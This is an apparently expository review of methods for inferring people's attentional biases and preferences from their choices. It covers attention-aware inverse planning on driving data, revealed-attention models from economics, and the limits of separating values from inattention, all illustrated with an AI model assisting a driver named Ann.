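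The new experiment also found differences between people that an agent could look for. Some participants tended to concentrate on one half of a maze even when both halves mattered. Those who did this more on one type of maze also tended to do it more on the other, with a correlation of 0.88. That people's habits can be this stable within a single task is encouraging, because tests of general attentional ability had failed to predict who would notice an unexpected object.

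Reviewers of *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* questioned whether self-reported awareness was a good measure. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues replied that in Ho and colleagues' data, the obstacles people rated themselves more aware of tended to be those other participants remembered better (a correlation of 0.86) and hovered over more often (0.76). One reviewer also suggested that attention might spread gradually along a path as people trace it, instead of working like a spotlight. The data can't rule this out, although path tracing alone wouldn't explain why people represent critical obstacles far from their route. The editors of *eLife* call the paper's methods convincing but think its treatment of attention could be refined.

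Departures from value-guided construal aren't always mistakes, which complicates its use as a standard for bias. People finished mazes faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the original model. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues think this may be because concentrating on one side, which isn't part of the model, helps people move quickly.

The spotlight also affects what an assistant should infer about Ann. If traffic cones usually stand next to parked cars, she may notice cones that don't matter because she is watching the cars. An assistant using the original model would mistake this for a bias toward cones.

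### Adding a bias and working backwards

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse et al., 2025) adapts value-guided construal so that an observer can estimate a person's attentional biases from their actions. It first adds biases to the forward model. For example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may watch for ice by default, while someone from southern California may tend to ignore it.

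Each kind of object gets a weight, written λ. (This is a different quantity from the λ in Sims's theory, which is the cost of information.) The total bias toward a construal C in a situation s is

H_λ(s, C) = λ_ice × (ice patches in C) + λ_cone × (cones in C) + λ_parked × (parked cars in C).

A negative weight means that the driver tends to ignore that kind of object, and a positive weight means that the driver tends to notice it. The chance of each construal now depends on both its value and the bias:

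P(C | s, λ) ∝ exp[VOR(s, C) + H_λ(s, C)].

If all the weights are zero, the driver attends only according to what attention is worth. The model measures bias against this standard, which depends on the penalty the observer assumes for each object in a construal. Here, that penalty is one point. Suppose Ann has no bias but is tired, so her penalty is three points per object. She would choose construals exactly as a driver with the one-point penalty and a weight of −2 for every kind of object would. The assistant could still tell if a driver neglected ice more than cones, but it couldn't tell general tiredness from a general bias against noticing things.

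The assistant observes a sequence of situations and actions, which Banerjee and colleagues call a trajectory and write ζ. It can't see which construal produced the trajectory, so it has to consider all of them:

P(ζ | λ) = Σ_C P(C | s₁, λ) × Π_t π_C(a_t | s_t).

The calculation has four steps:

1. For each construal, work out the plan that a driver would make with it.
2. Multiply together the probabilities of the observed actions under that plan.
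3. Multiply the result by the probability that a driver with bias λ would have that construal at the start.
4. Add up the results for all the construals.

When there are several trips, the assistant multiplies their totals together. It then searches for the weights that make the observed driving most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation. Banerjee and colleagues call the whole procedure attention-aware inverse planning.

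### Ann and the ice

In a small example with invented figures, Ann's lane has one patch of ice, so she has only two possible construals, one with the ice and one without it. If she takes the ice into account, she plans to drive around it, and that plan is worth 95 points. If she doesn't, she plans to drive straight on, which is worth 92 points because she may skid. Including the ice carries a one-point penalty, so its net advantage is 95 − 92 − 1 = 2 points.

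The chance that she attends to the ice is then

1 / (1 + e^−(2 + λ)),

where λ is her bias about ice. With no bias, this is 0.88. With a weight of −3, it falls to 0.27.

Suppose that she follows her plan 95% of the time, and otherwise does the opposite. With no bias, the chance that she drives straight over the ice is

(0.88 × 0.05) + (0.12 × 0.95) ≈ 0.16.

With a weight of −3, it is

(0.27 × 0.05) + (0.73 × 0.95) ≈ 0.71.

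Ann is therefore about 4.5 times as likely to drive straight on with a weight of −3 as with no bias. If one driver in ten has that bias and the rest have none, then after the assistant sees her drive straight on once, the chance that she has it is still only about one in three. After three such trips, each with a fresh chance to notice the ice, the chance is about 91%.

The assistant can also estimate the size of the bias. If Ann drives straight over the ice on seven out of ten trips, the most likely weight is about −3. Six trips would give about −2.5, and eight about −3.6. If she drove over it on all ten, no single number would fit best, because a more negative weight would always fit the record slightly better. The assistant would know that she has a strong bias but couldn't estimate its exact size.

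An AI agent would learn little or nothing about Ann's bias from some other scenes. Suppose the ice is on a side street that Ann won't enter. Both construals lead her to drive straight on, so the chance of seeing her do so is 0.95 whatever her bias is. Now suppose the stakes are very high because the ice is beside a deep ditch, and driving straight on is worth only 55 points. Including the ice then has a net advantage of 39 points, so a weight of −3 makes almost no difference.

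| Where the ice is | Bias about ice | Chance Ann attends to it | Chance she drives straight on |
|---|---|---|---|
| In her lane | None | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| In her lane | −3 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| On a side street | None | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| On a side street | −3 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| In her lane, beside a ditch | None | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| In her lane, beside a ditch | −3 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

On the side street, the bias makes Ann about fifteen times less likely to attend to the ice but doesn't change how she drives. Near the ditch, the danger outweighs the bias, so she attends to the ice anyway. The assistant can learn about her bias only where attention changes what she does and the stakes are low enough for the bias to affect her attention.

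### A thousand simulated drivers

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method in DrivingWorld, a simple driving game on a grid. The driver earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses one or two for each move. The driver also loses 10 points for hitting a cone and 100 for hitting a parked car, which ends the trip. Driving on ice has no penalty, but the car has a 40% chance of slipping to the left or right, possibly into an obstacle.

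In one scene with two patches of ice, a driver with a weight of −10 for ice drives over the first patch but avoids the second, while a driver with a weight of −100 drives over both and risks hitting parked cars. A driver who hits a parked car loses about 200 points in total, because they also fail to reach the goal. If there are cars on both sides of a patch, a 40% chance of slipping therefore means an average loss of about 80 points, which outweighs a bias of −10 but not one of −100.

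The main test used 1,000 simulated drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made 125 trips, five in each of 25 scenes. The method estimated all three weights from the trips alone. Its estimates for ice and cones were accurate over a wide range of weights, but those for parked cars were less accurate.

Banerjee and colleagues explain that the value of noticing a parked car outweighs any bias about it. A driver who overlooks one directly ahead loses about 200 points, so a driver with a weight of −50 and a driver with no bias both attend to it and steer around it. A driver who hits a cone loses only 10 points, so a moderate bias is enough to make a driver ignore cones, which visibly changes their driving. Bias about ice may be easy to measure because the danger of ice depends on what is next to it, so different scenes test different strengths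 of bias.

In the simulation, the bias about parked cars does no harm because it never changes anyone's driving, so failing to measure it matters less than it might seem. But the simulation assumes that people reliably notice whatever would be disastrous to miss, and real drivers sometimes hit parked cars. If people miss dangerous objects more often than the model assumes, real biases about those objects may be easier to detect than in the simulation, and also more harmful.

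### Overlooking ice or liking it

Most methods for explaining behaviour would interpret Ann's driving differently. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals or rewards that best explain a person's actions, usually assuming that the person sees the whole situation and acts almost optimally. If Ann keeps driving over ice, these assumptions imply that she likes ice, doesn't mind the risk or often acts at random.

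These explanations lead to different predictions. In the worked example, driving around the ice is worth three points more than driving straight on. An observer who assumes that Ann has noticed the ice could explain her choice to drive straight on by inferring that she values driving on ice at just over three points. But a driver with that preference should also go slightly out of her way to reach a harmless patch of ice, while a driver who overlooks ice wouldn't.

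To compare the methods, Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 trips by a simulated driver with a weight of −10 for ice and 10 for cones. They gave the inverse reinforcement learning method the true rewards but let it add bonuses for driving on ice. It could also adjust how consistently the driver chose good actions, how often she acted at random, and how much she valued later rewards.

Even the best fit was poor. The original driver crossed two patches of ice between cones about equally often. The driver reconstructed by inverse reinforcement learning crossed the first patch, mostly avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also drove more erratically overall, presumably because the method had to treat part of the oversight as random error.

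This comparison doesn't show how often inverse reinforcement learning fails, because Banerjee and colleagues chose the scene to show that it can. They also simulated the driver with their own model, which gave their method an advantage, and they present their method's score as the best that any method could achieve. A richer set of bonuses, such as a separate one for each square of the grid, might fit this scene better, but it would be little use for predicting how the driver would behave on another road.

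### Real traffic, simulated drivers

Real roads are much harder to model than a grid. With 15 other vehicles in view, there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible construals, and the observer needs a plan for each one. To reduce the work, Banerjee and colleagues considered only the 15 construals that contain a single vehicle. For each one, they hid all the other vehicles from the same neural network, which had already learned to drive in a simulator, instead of calculating a new plan.

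In one motorway scene, the network needed to pass a slower vehicle to reach its goal. It drove around the slower vehicle when it could see every vehicle, and did much the same when it could see only the slower one. When it could see only a vehicle behind it, it drove straight toward the goal and crashed.

The scenes came from recordings of real traffic published by Waymo, a company that develops self-driving cars. Banerjee and colleagues picked ten in which one car interacted closely with others, for example by merging or giving way. The network drove that car, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Three weights described each simulated driver's biases. The first concerned how far another vehicle was from straight ahead, the second how much its direction of travel differed from the driver's, and the third whether it was getting closer or further away.

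Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers with different weights. Each driver made eight nine-second trips through each of ten scenes, for a total of 12 minutes of driving. The estimated weights corresponded closely enough to the true ones for the researchers to call the recovery reliable. When they varied the amount of data from 1.5 to 75 minutes, accuracy levelled off at about 12 minutes. Estimating one driver's weights took about three and a half minutes on a laptop, after an hour of preparation on a more powerful computer.

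An assistant would probably need much more than 12 minutes of Ann's ordinary driving. The ten scenes were full of moments when overlooking a vehicle could cause a crash, while most of her journey would be more like the side street in the worked example. The simulated drivers also faced each scene eight times, with a new chance to notice or overlook each vehicle, whereas Ann never drives through exactly the same traffic twice.

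### What the method still needs

The biggest limitation is that none of these estimates came from human driving. The Waymo data contain the movements of real vehicles, but Banerjee and colleagues generated the simulated drivers' attention with the same model they then used to estimate it. Their tests show that the method can recover biases if people attend and plan as the model assumes, but not whether people do. The evidence from the mazes suggests that the model needs at least some revision.

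The model also assumes that a driver chooses one construal at the start of a trip and keeps it. This might be reasonable for nine seconds, but not if a child runs into the road. Ho and colleagues had already extended their model so that people could change their construal while planning, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest doing something similar when new objects appear. A construal with only one vehicle also can't describe a driver who watches the car ahead and checks the one behind.

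The observer also has to know what the driver wants. The assistant doesn't know how much Ann minds arriving late or scratching her car, whereas Banerjee and colleagues gave the method the true rewards. They suggest inferring rewards and biases together. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related method that estimates a person's rewards and cost of acquiring information from the same choices.

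Finally, the researchers chose in advance which biases to look for. If Ann ignores cyclists, a method with weights only for ice, cones and parked cars can't detect this, and may wrongly attribute her behavior to one of the biases on its list. Learning the relevant features from data would avoid this problem but require many more trips, and the results might be harder to interpret.

Banerjee and colleagues call validation on human behaviour an important next step, but no such test seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest work estimates how far ahead people plan rather than what they attend to. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), participants did two simulated road tasks, and a method that allowed for limited and changing foresight imitated them better than a standard method did. Its estimates of how far ahead each person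 planned also correlated with separate psychological measures. However, on the motorway task, retraining the method only weakly reproduced the estimated changes in foresight.

A similar test for attention would need an independent record of what people noticed, such as ratings or recall questions after each trip. The existing maze experiments have this, but people's moves in them may reveal too little about what they noticed. In da Silva Castanheira and colleagues' experiment, participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds and stayed close to the best path. Someone who noticed every obstacle would often have made the same moves as someone who noticed only the important ones. A better test would use scenes in which overlooking an object changes the route without causing disaster, and would show each person enough of them to estimate that person's biases.

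## What choices alone reveal about attention

The assistant in Ann's car needed a detailed model of driving and had to know what she wanted from each trip. Economists have studied how much an observer can learn from only a record of which options a person had and which one she chose.

Suppose Ann orders lunch through an app. The menu changes from day to day as dishes sell out. An AI assistant records each menu and her order, but not how far she scrolls. The same methods apply to applicants on a shortlist or articles on a reading list, as long as the person chooses repeatedly from overlapping lists and their tastes stay the same.

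### Why inattention can explain any choice

In the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, Ann prefers soup to curry if she orders soup when curry is available. This assumes that she considered the curry. If it was at the bottom of a long menu, she may have missed it even though she likes it better.

A person's consideration set contains the options she considers, out of all those on offer. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) write Γ(S) for her consideration set when the options on offer are S. They assume that she has a fixed ranking of all the options and chooses the highest-ranked one in Γ(S).

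Without further assumptions, this model fits any record of choices. Suppose Ann considered only the dish she ordered each day. Whatever her tastes, that dish was the best one she considered, so her orders reveal nothing about what she likes. Cheung, Lin and Sheu (2026) point out in *Revealed Attentional Interference* that the same explanation works when her choices from the same list vary. If Ann orders soup on 60% of the days with a particular list, an observer can claim that she considered only the soup on those days.

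To learn anything, the observer therefore has to assume something about attention. Economists have mostly made assumptions about how attention changes when the list gets longer or shorter.

### The attention filter

Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an option Ann wasn't considering leaves her consideration set unchanged:

Γ(S without x) = Γ(S) whenever x is not in Γ(S).

They call any pattern of attention that meets this condition an attention filter. If Ann doesn't know that the app offers curry, she won't notice when it sells out, so she will keep considering the same dishes. The condition also holds if she deliberately decides which dishes are worth reading about, because losing a dish she was ignoring gives her no reason to change her mind about the others. Many simple habits meet the condition too, such as looking only at the three cheapest dishes.

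Suppose the app offers three dishes, x, y and z. Ann orders x when all three are available and y when z has sold out. The assistant can reason as follows:

1. If Ann had not been considering z in the full list, removing it would have left her consideration set unchanged, and she would still have ordered x. She ordered y, so she had considered z.
2. She ordered x while considering z, so she prefers x to z.
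3. She ordered x when y was available and y when x was available. Her tastes are fixed, so she must have overlooked something. If she prefers x to y, she overlooked x in the short list. If she prefers y to x, she overlooked y in the full list.

Ann's order on another day can show which dish she overlooked. Suppose y sells out and she orders z from the remaining two. Removing y from the full list changed her order from x to z, so she had considered y there and prefers x to y. She therefore overlooked x when she ordered y from the list of x and y. She must also have overlooked x when she ordered z, because she prefers x to z.

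Ann apparently notices x only when both y and z are available. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest how this could happen. If x is hard to find and the choice between y and z is difficult, she may search the whole list only when she sees both y and z. The assistant still can't tell whether she prefers y or z.

If Ann had ordered x from the list of x and z, the assistant couldn't have told which dish she overlooked. Her orders would then match what marketers call the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy (here z) shifts people's choices from y to x. The decoy may draw attention to x or give people a reason to choose it, for example because x is clearly better than the decoy. The attention filter implies only that Ann prefers x to z.

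If removing an unchosen option changes a person's choice, she had considered that option and likes it less than what she first chose. An observer can also chain these comparisons, so if Ann prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, choices reveal nothing more about preferences. An observer can be certain that Ann overlooked a dish only if these comparisons show that she prefers it to the one she ordered.

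Some records contradict the assumption. Suppose Ann orders x from {x, y, a} but a from {x, a}. This implies that she prefers x to y. If she also orders y from {x, y, b} but b from {y, b}, she must prefer y to x. No combination of an attention filter and a fixed ranking can produce all four choices.

### When the favourite is out of sight

An observer who ignores attention can misread choices that look unambiguous. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a customer who visits only the first aisle of a supermarket. The aisle has room for two products, and the shop puts y and z there whenever it has them. Product x is too bulky to share an aisle with y, and t goes in the first aisle only if space is left. The customer likes t best, followed by x, z and y.

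A shopper never buys x when y is in stock, and she buys y when the shop has only those two. One proposed rule for judging what is good for people, which relies on choices without a model of attention, would conclude that she is better off with y than with x. But when x, y, z and t are all in stock, she buys z. If y sells out, she switches to x, and if z then sells out too, she switches to t. Under the attention filter, the first switch shows that she prefers z to y, and the second shows that she prefers x to z. The filter therefore correctly implies that she prefers x to y.

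The attention filter is less plausible when the length of a list affects how carefully people read it. Suppose Ann reads every dish on a list of up to four but only the first two on a longer one. She considers two dishes from a list of five, but if the fifth sells out, she considers all four that remain, even though she never considered the fifth. The assumption can also fail when people learn something from which dishes are on the list. If a fish dish that Ann was ignoring sells out, she may decide that the fish must be good today and look at the other fish dishes.

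### What consistent choices hide

This method yields information only from inconsistent choices, which is a large practical drawback. If Ann always orders the highest dish in a single ranking, removing a dish she didn't order never changes her choice, so the method can't show whether she read the whole list or looked only at the dish she ordered.

Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, measured how much the standard attention-filter model reveals about people's preferences, using data from an earlier experiment by Inoue and Shirai. There were 45 pairs of options to compare. The model revealed no preferences for 63% of people, and an average of only about one comparison per person. About a third of people chose with complete consistency, which would account for roughly half of those for whom the model revealed nothing.

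Freer and Nosratabadi propose an attention floor, a minimum number of options that a person considers before choosing. Suppose Ann orders x from {x, z}, x from {x, y, w} and y from {y, w}. These choices are consistent, so we can't infer anything about her tastes from the attention filter alone. If we add a floor of two, she must have considered both dishes in each pair, so she prefers x to z and y to w. She must also have compared x with y or w when all three were available. If she compared it with w, she prefers x to w. If she compared it with y, she prefers x to y, and since she prefers y to w, she again prefers x to w.

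By assuming that each person considered at least two options, Freer and Nosratabadi could infer at least five comparisons for every person in the experimental data. The average was nine, about a third of what they could have recovered by assuming full attention. Of the people whose choices fitted the standard model, fewer than 1% made choices that did not fit the stricter one. Freer and Nosratabadi therefore think the extra assumption barely reduces the model's fit.

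The good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who chooses consistently will fit a model with any attention floor, even if they never compared options. A floor of two is implausible for someone who orders her usual lunch without looking at the menu or buys the only brand she has heard of.

Assuming that Ann always considers at least two dishes also prevents the assistant from finding some oversights. When the list has only two dishes, the assistant can never conclude that she missed one. In the earlier three-dish example, she ordered y over x and z over x, but ordered x from the full list. Under the assumption, her first two choices mean that she prefers both y and z to x. She would also have considered at least one of them when choosing from the full list, so she would not have ordered x. The assistant would have to reject the assumption or suppose that her tastes had changed.

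### Attention that varies from day to day

An attention filter also requires Ann to consider the same dishes every time she sees the same list. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, object that an online shopper would always have to use the same search terms, search engine and device. They instead give each possible consideration set a probability. The probability that Ann considers exactly the dishes in T when the list is S is written μ(T | S). Their only assumption, called monotonic attention, is that removing a dish outside T never makes T less likely:

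μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S without a) whenever a is not in T.

If consideration sets compete for attention, removing an option from the list makes each remaining set at least as likely to be considered. Suppose Ann orders dish b less often when c has sold out. The sets that contain b but not c are at least as likely as before, so the lost orders must have come from sets that contained both dishes. She chose b from those sets, so she prefers b to c.

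An observer needs many choices from each list to estimate these probabilities. The choices can come from different people only if those people all have the same tastes. Kashaev and Aguiar (2021), in *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, allow tastes to differ and assume only that the mix of tastes in the population doesn't depend on the list. They prove that either this assumption or monotonic attention alone can fit any data, but that some data contradict the two together. If that happens, an observer can't tell from the choices alone which assumption was wrong.

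The assumption of monotonic attention is implausible for people who find long lists overwhelming. If Ann always looks at only the first dish in a list of thirty, the assumption requires her to still look at only that dish even when the list shrinks to three.

Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Overload*, make an assumption that suits such people better. They write φ(a | S) for the probability that a person notices option a in list S, whatever else she notices. Their assumption is that an option never becomes more likely to be noticed when the list grows:

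φ(a | S) ≤ φ(a | T) whenever T is a shorter list within S that contains a.

People can look at more options on a longer list even though they are less likely to notice each one. For example, someone might inspect three out of four dishes on average on one menu and five out of ten on another, so the chance of noticing any one dish falls from 75% to 50%. Cattaneo and colleagues cite eye-tracking research that found this kind of pattern.

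The choice between the two assumptions can change what an observer concludes from the same orders, as this example from *Attention Overload* shows.

| Dishes available | Orders a | Orders b | Orders c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| a, b | 80% | 20% | – |
| a, c | 80% | – | 20% |
| b, c | – | 50% | 50% |

When c sells out, orders for b fall from 30% to 20%, so monotonic attention implies that Ann prefers b to c. But orders for c fall by the same amount when b sells out, which implies that she prefers c to b, so the data contradict monotonic attention.

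Ann's choices are compatible with attention overload, under which she notices an item at least as often in a shorter list as in the full one. She orders b from the full list 30% of the time, so she must notice it at least that often there, and therefore at least that often when choosing between a and b. If she preferred b to a, she would order b from the pair whenever she noticed it, which would be at least 30% of the time. She orders it only 20% of the time, so she must prefer a to b. By the same argument, she prefers a to c.

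### How often does a person notice an option?

Attention overload also places limits on how often Ann notices a dish:

highest share of orders for a in any list that includes all of S ≤ φ(a | S) ≤ lowest share of orders for a or anything better in any list within S that contains a.

The lower limit holds because Ann can't order a dish she hasn't noticed, and she notices it at least as often in S as in any longer list. The upper limit holds because whenever she notices dish a, she orders either a or something she likes better. If she rarely orders a or anything better from a short list, she must rarely notice a in that list, and she notices it no more often in a longer one.

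Cattaneo and colleagues give another example, with four options.

| Dishes available | Orders a | Orders b | Orders c | Orders d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 5% | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| a, b, c | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| b, c, d | – | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| a, b | 90% | 10% | – | – |

Ann likes d less than b and c, although an assistant that judged by the first row would take d for her favourite. When only b, c and d are available, she never orders d, even though she must still notice it at least 75% of the time. Whenever she notices d, she must also notice something she likes better. If b were the only option she preferred to d, she would order b at least 75% of the time, but she orders it only 70% of the time. She orders c only 30% of the time, so c can't be the only one either, and she must prefer both to d. Similar reasoning shows that she likes a best.

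Because a is her favourite, she orders it whenever she notices it, so in the full list she notices it exactly 5% of the time. She notices b and c between 10% and 25% of the time each, and d between 75% and 100%. She orders d most often, even though it is her least favourite.

The assistant can't tell from these orders whether Ann prefers b or c. Suppose it also learns that she orders b 70% of the time when only those two are available. If it assumes that she looks at b alone at most 60% of the time, she must sometimes consider both and choose b, so she prefers b. This 60% limit works like a milder attention floor, because she may still overlook one of the two dishes on most days. If the assistant more cautiously set the limit at 80%, it couldn't infer from the 70% which dish she prefers.

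Attention overload is implausible when additional options draw attention to existing ones. For example, a second vegan dish may lead Ann to notice that the list has a vegan section. The basic model also assumes that everyone in the data has the same tastes. Cattaneo and colleagues extend it to people with different tastes when the observer knows the order in which the options appeared. In a travel-choice experiment, the preferences they inferred with this extension closely matched participants' reported rankings. This supports the extension's estimates of preferences but does not directly test its estimates of what people noticed.

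### What highlighting can do

The app may highlight some dishes to direct Ann's attention. Cheung and colleagues model two obstacles to learning from her choices after this highlighting. The highlighted dishes may fail to enter her consideration set, or they may enter it and push out dishes she would otherwise have considered.

Permeation (β) is the probability that the highlighted dishes enter the set Ann considers. Displacement (α) is the probability that, once there, they replace everything else she was considering. The observer knows what the app highlighted and what Ann ordered, but not what she would have considered without the highlighting.

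Suppose the app highlights Ann's favourite dish on 80% of days, but she orders it on only 20%. She orders it whenever the highlighting gets through, so

β × 0.8 ≤ 0.2,

and permeation is at most 25%. The orders don't show that the highlighting had any effect, because Ann might have found the dish herself on every day she ordered it. In the three special cases that Cheung and colleagues examine, where displacement is certain, impossible or as likely as permeation, her choices reveal only an upper limit on permeation.

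Adding the assumption of monotonic attention can provide a lower limit on the highlighting's effect. If Ann's orders change in a way that her own attention could not produce under that assumption, the highlighting must have caused some of the change. But if Ann reads short lists more carefully than long ones, her own attention may break the assumption, and the assistant could mistake an effect of the list's length for an effect of its highlighting.

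Cheung and colleagues illustrate their method with simulated choices, not human data. They also assume that highlighting changes only which dishes Ann considers. If she treats the highlighting as a recommendation, it may also change which dish she wants.

### Comparing choices with the facts

Consideration sets describe which options a person notices, but not what she learns about them. Ann might consider every applicant on a shortlist and still skip the diversity section of every CV. To detect this kind of inattention, an observer can record each choice together with the facts at the time. If Ann's choices vary with a fact she could have learned only by reading, she must have taken in something about it.

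*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) uses such records to test whether people weigh the benefit of information against the effort of getting it. Sims's theory of rational inattention is one version of this idea, but the test doesn't assume any particular formula for the effort. It has two conditions.

The first condition is that no other choice would have paid more on average, given what the person's choices show she had learned. For example, suppose two states of the world are equally likely, and a correct bet on either pays the same prize. When she bets on the first state, that state should be the true one at least half the time.

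The second condition concerns how a person divides her attention between problems. In an example from Caplin and Dean, a correct answer in problem A pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other, while problem B pays 10 in either state. The states are equally likely, so a correct answer is worth 15 on average in A and 10 in B. The person is right two-thirds of the time in A and three-quarters of the time in B, and is equally accurate in both states. Her total expected payoff is

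(2/3 × 15) + (3/4 × 10) = 17.5.

If she had used her more careful approach in A and her less careful one in B, she would have expected

(3/4 × 15) + (2/3 × 10) ≈ 17.9.

Both arrangements use the same two ways of paying attention, so the total effort is the same. However heavily she weighs effort, it can't explain why she chose the arrangement that pays less.

In the first of Caplin and Dean's experiments, 46 students saw screens of 100 red and blue balls and bet on whether 49 or 51 were red. Each student saw 50 screens at each of four prize levels, with no time limit. Accuracy rose from 62% when a correct bet paid $2 to 77% when it paid $30. Only one student clearly violated the condition on choices, and 83% showed no statistically significant violation of the condition on attention.

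Another experiment tested whether a new option could lead people to look more carefully. When they could choose only between a fixed $23 and an option that paid $21 or $25, they had little reason to count the balls. Adding a third option that paid $40 or nothing made counting worthwhile. When the second option paid $25, people chose it 39% of the time, up from 23% without the third option, presumably because more of them found out that it paid the higher amount. In that experiment, 65% of people showed no significant violation of the condition on attention. They may still have made small errors, but the losses from violations were generally small.

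Even when someone passes the test, her choices reveal only a range for what attention costs her. If the accuracy figures from the first experiment came from one person, being right an extra 15% of the time would have been worth 30 cents when the prize was $2 and $4.50 when it was $30. She made the extra effort only for the larger prize, so it must have cost her between 30 cents and $4.50.

The test assumes that the same way of paying attention takes the same effort in every problem. This is reasonable for screens of coloured balls, but less so for CVs, where one applicant may put the diversity work in a clear list and another may mention it in the middle of a long paragraph. Ann also never sees the same CV fifty times.

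The agent in Ann's lab could instead add a diversity section to a random subset of otherwise similar practice CVs and compare how often she invites applicants with and without it. If the section changes her decisions, she must be taking in at least some of it. If it doesn't, she may be skipping it, or reading it and giving it no weight.

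## Telling inattention from different values

Suppose Ann drives over a patch of ice in her lane. If she didn't notice it, a warning would help her do what she already wanted. If she noticed it and didn't mind, the warning would be a nuisance, and an assistant that braked for her would be overruling her decision. Banerjee and colleagues didn't have to tell these cases apart in their driving simulations, because they gave their method the true rewards. An assistant in a real car would have to infer both Ann's values and her attention from the same trips.

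### Why any goal can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour cannot separate the two without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes her false beliefs, biases and other limitations, so it would include her inattention. Her behaviour in every possible situation, called her policy π, is then

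π = p(R).

The first part of their argument has three steps:

1. At best, an observer can learn the whole of π.
2. For any reward, there is a planner that produces π. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π.
3. So π doesn't rule out any reward.

Observing more trips wouldn't help, because the first step already assumes complete knowledge of how Ann drives. Inverse reinforcement learning has a milder version of this problem even when people act optimally, since several rewards can explain the same actions. An observer can mostly solve the milder version by watching the person in enough different tasks.

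A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. The second part of their argument is that this doesn't help:

1. A short extra program can turn any pair that fits into π, by applying the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits is much simpler than π.
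2. A short program can also build certain absurd pairs from π. These are therefore about as simple as a pair can be.
3. A pair that people would find reasonable is probably more complex, because it contains details about the person's biases that π doesn't.
4. So a preference for simplicity favours the absurd pairs.

The table applies this to Ann. All of these pairs produce exactly the same driving.

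| What Ann values | How she turns it into driving |
|---|---|
| Arriving safely and avoiding ice | She plans well but often overlooks ice |
| Nothing at all | She follows a fixed routine |
| Doing exactly what she does at each moment | She always takes the best action available |
| Not doing what she does at each moment | She always takes the worst action available |
| The opposite of arriving safely and avoiding ice | She plans as in the first row, but to get the opposite of what she values |

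The last pair reverses both the values and the planner of the first, so the two pairs are about equally complex. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell even whether Ann wants to arrive.

Opposite goals can also lead to the same action in less contrived cases. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, a player with a strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he looks so confident. We could watch what she does when she knows his hand, but we would be assuming that she wants the same thing both times.

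Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that reasonable pairs are more complex. They cite as evidence that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as irrational. The measure of complexity also depends on the choice of programming language. But the first part of the argument doesn't rely on any of this.

An observer therefore needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's values or planning that don't come from her behaviour alone. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some of these assumptions. The driving simulations showed that an assistant can sometimes tell whether Ann overlooks ice or likes it, but its designers first had to narrow the possible explanations to those two.

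### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested three such assumptions. The first, that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks, is not enough by itself, because someone could consistently plan to get the opposite of what she values. They therefore added the assumption either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows her goals in some of the tasks.

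The researchers simulated people moving around grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly, and others were short-sighted, easily tempted, or over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type also had a version that acted more randomly. A neural network learned how a person planned, and the researchers used it to infer what the person valued. They scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred values.

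| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67% |
| Assume the person is optimal apart from random errors | 80% |
| Learn how the person plans from tasks with known goals | 90% |
| Learn planning and values together, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learn planning and values together, without that start | 3% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour well, but the values it inferred were almost worthless. On new grids, it predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, compared with 64% for the same method with an optimal start. An assistant could likewise predict Ann's driving well and still be wrong about what she wants.

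When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning calculation scored 98%, while the neural network methods scored about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of accuracy outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. That seems too pessimistic, because the exact calculation averaged only 72% across all the simulated people and scored below 10% for some of the more random ones.

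The study included no human data, and none of the simulated people overlooked objects. We would also need to apply its assumptions to Ann with care. We can safely assume that she doesn't want to hit a parked car, but danger can outweigh a bias, so her driving near parked cars may reveal little about her attention on an empty road. It might be better to pay her to avoid ice in a low-stakes driving game, provided her attention in the game is similar to her attention on the road.

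### Pointing out the ice

The assistant could also point out the ice and see whether Ann's driving changes. Suppose it considers two explanations equally likely (all figures here are invented). In the first, Ann wants to avoid ice but often overlooks it, so she drives over it on 71% of trips, as in the earlier example of a bias of −3. In the second, she notices every patch and doesn't mind it, and she drives over it on 71% of trips because that is usually more convenient. Both explanations predict the same record, so even a thousand ordinary trips wouldn't help the assistant decide between them.

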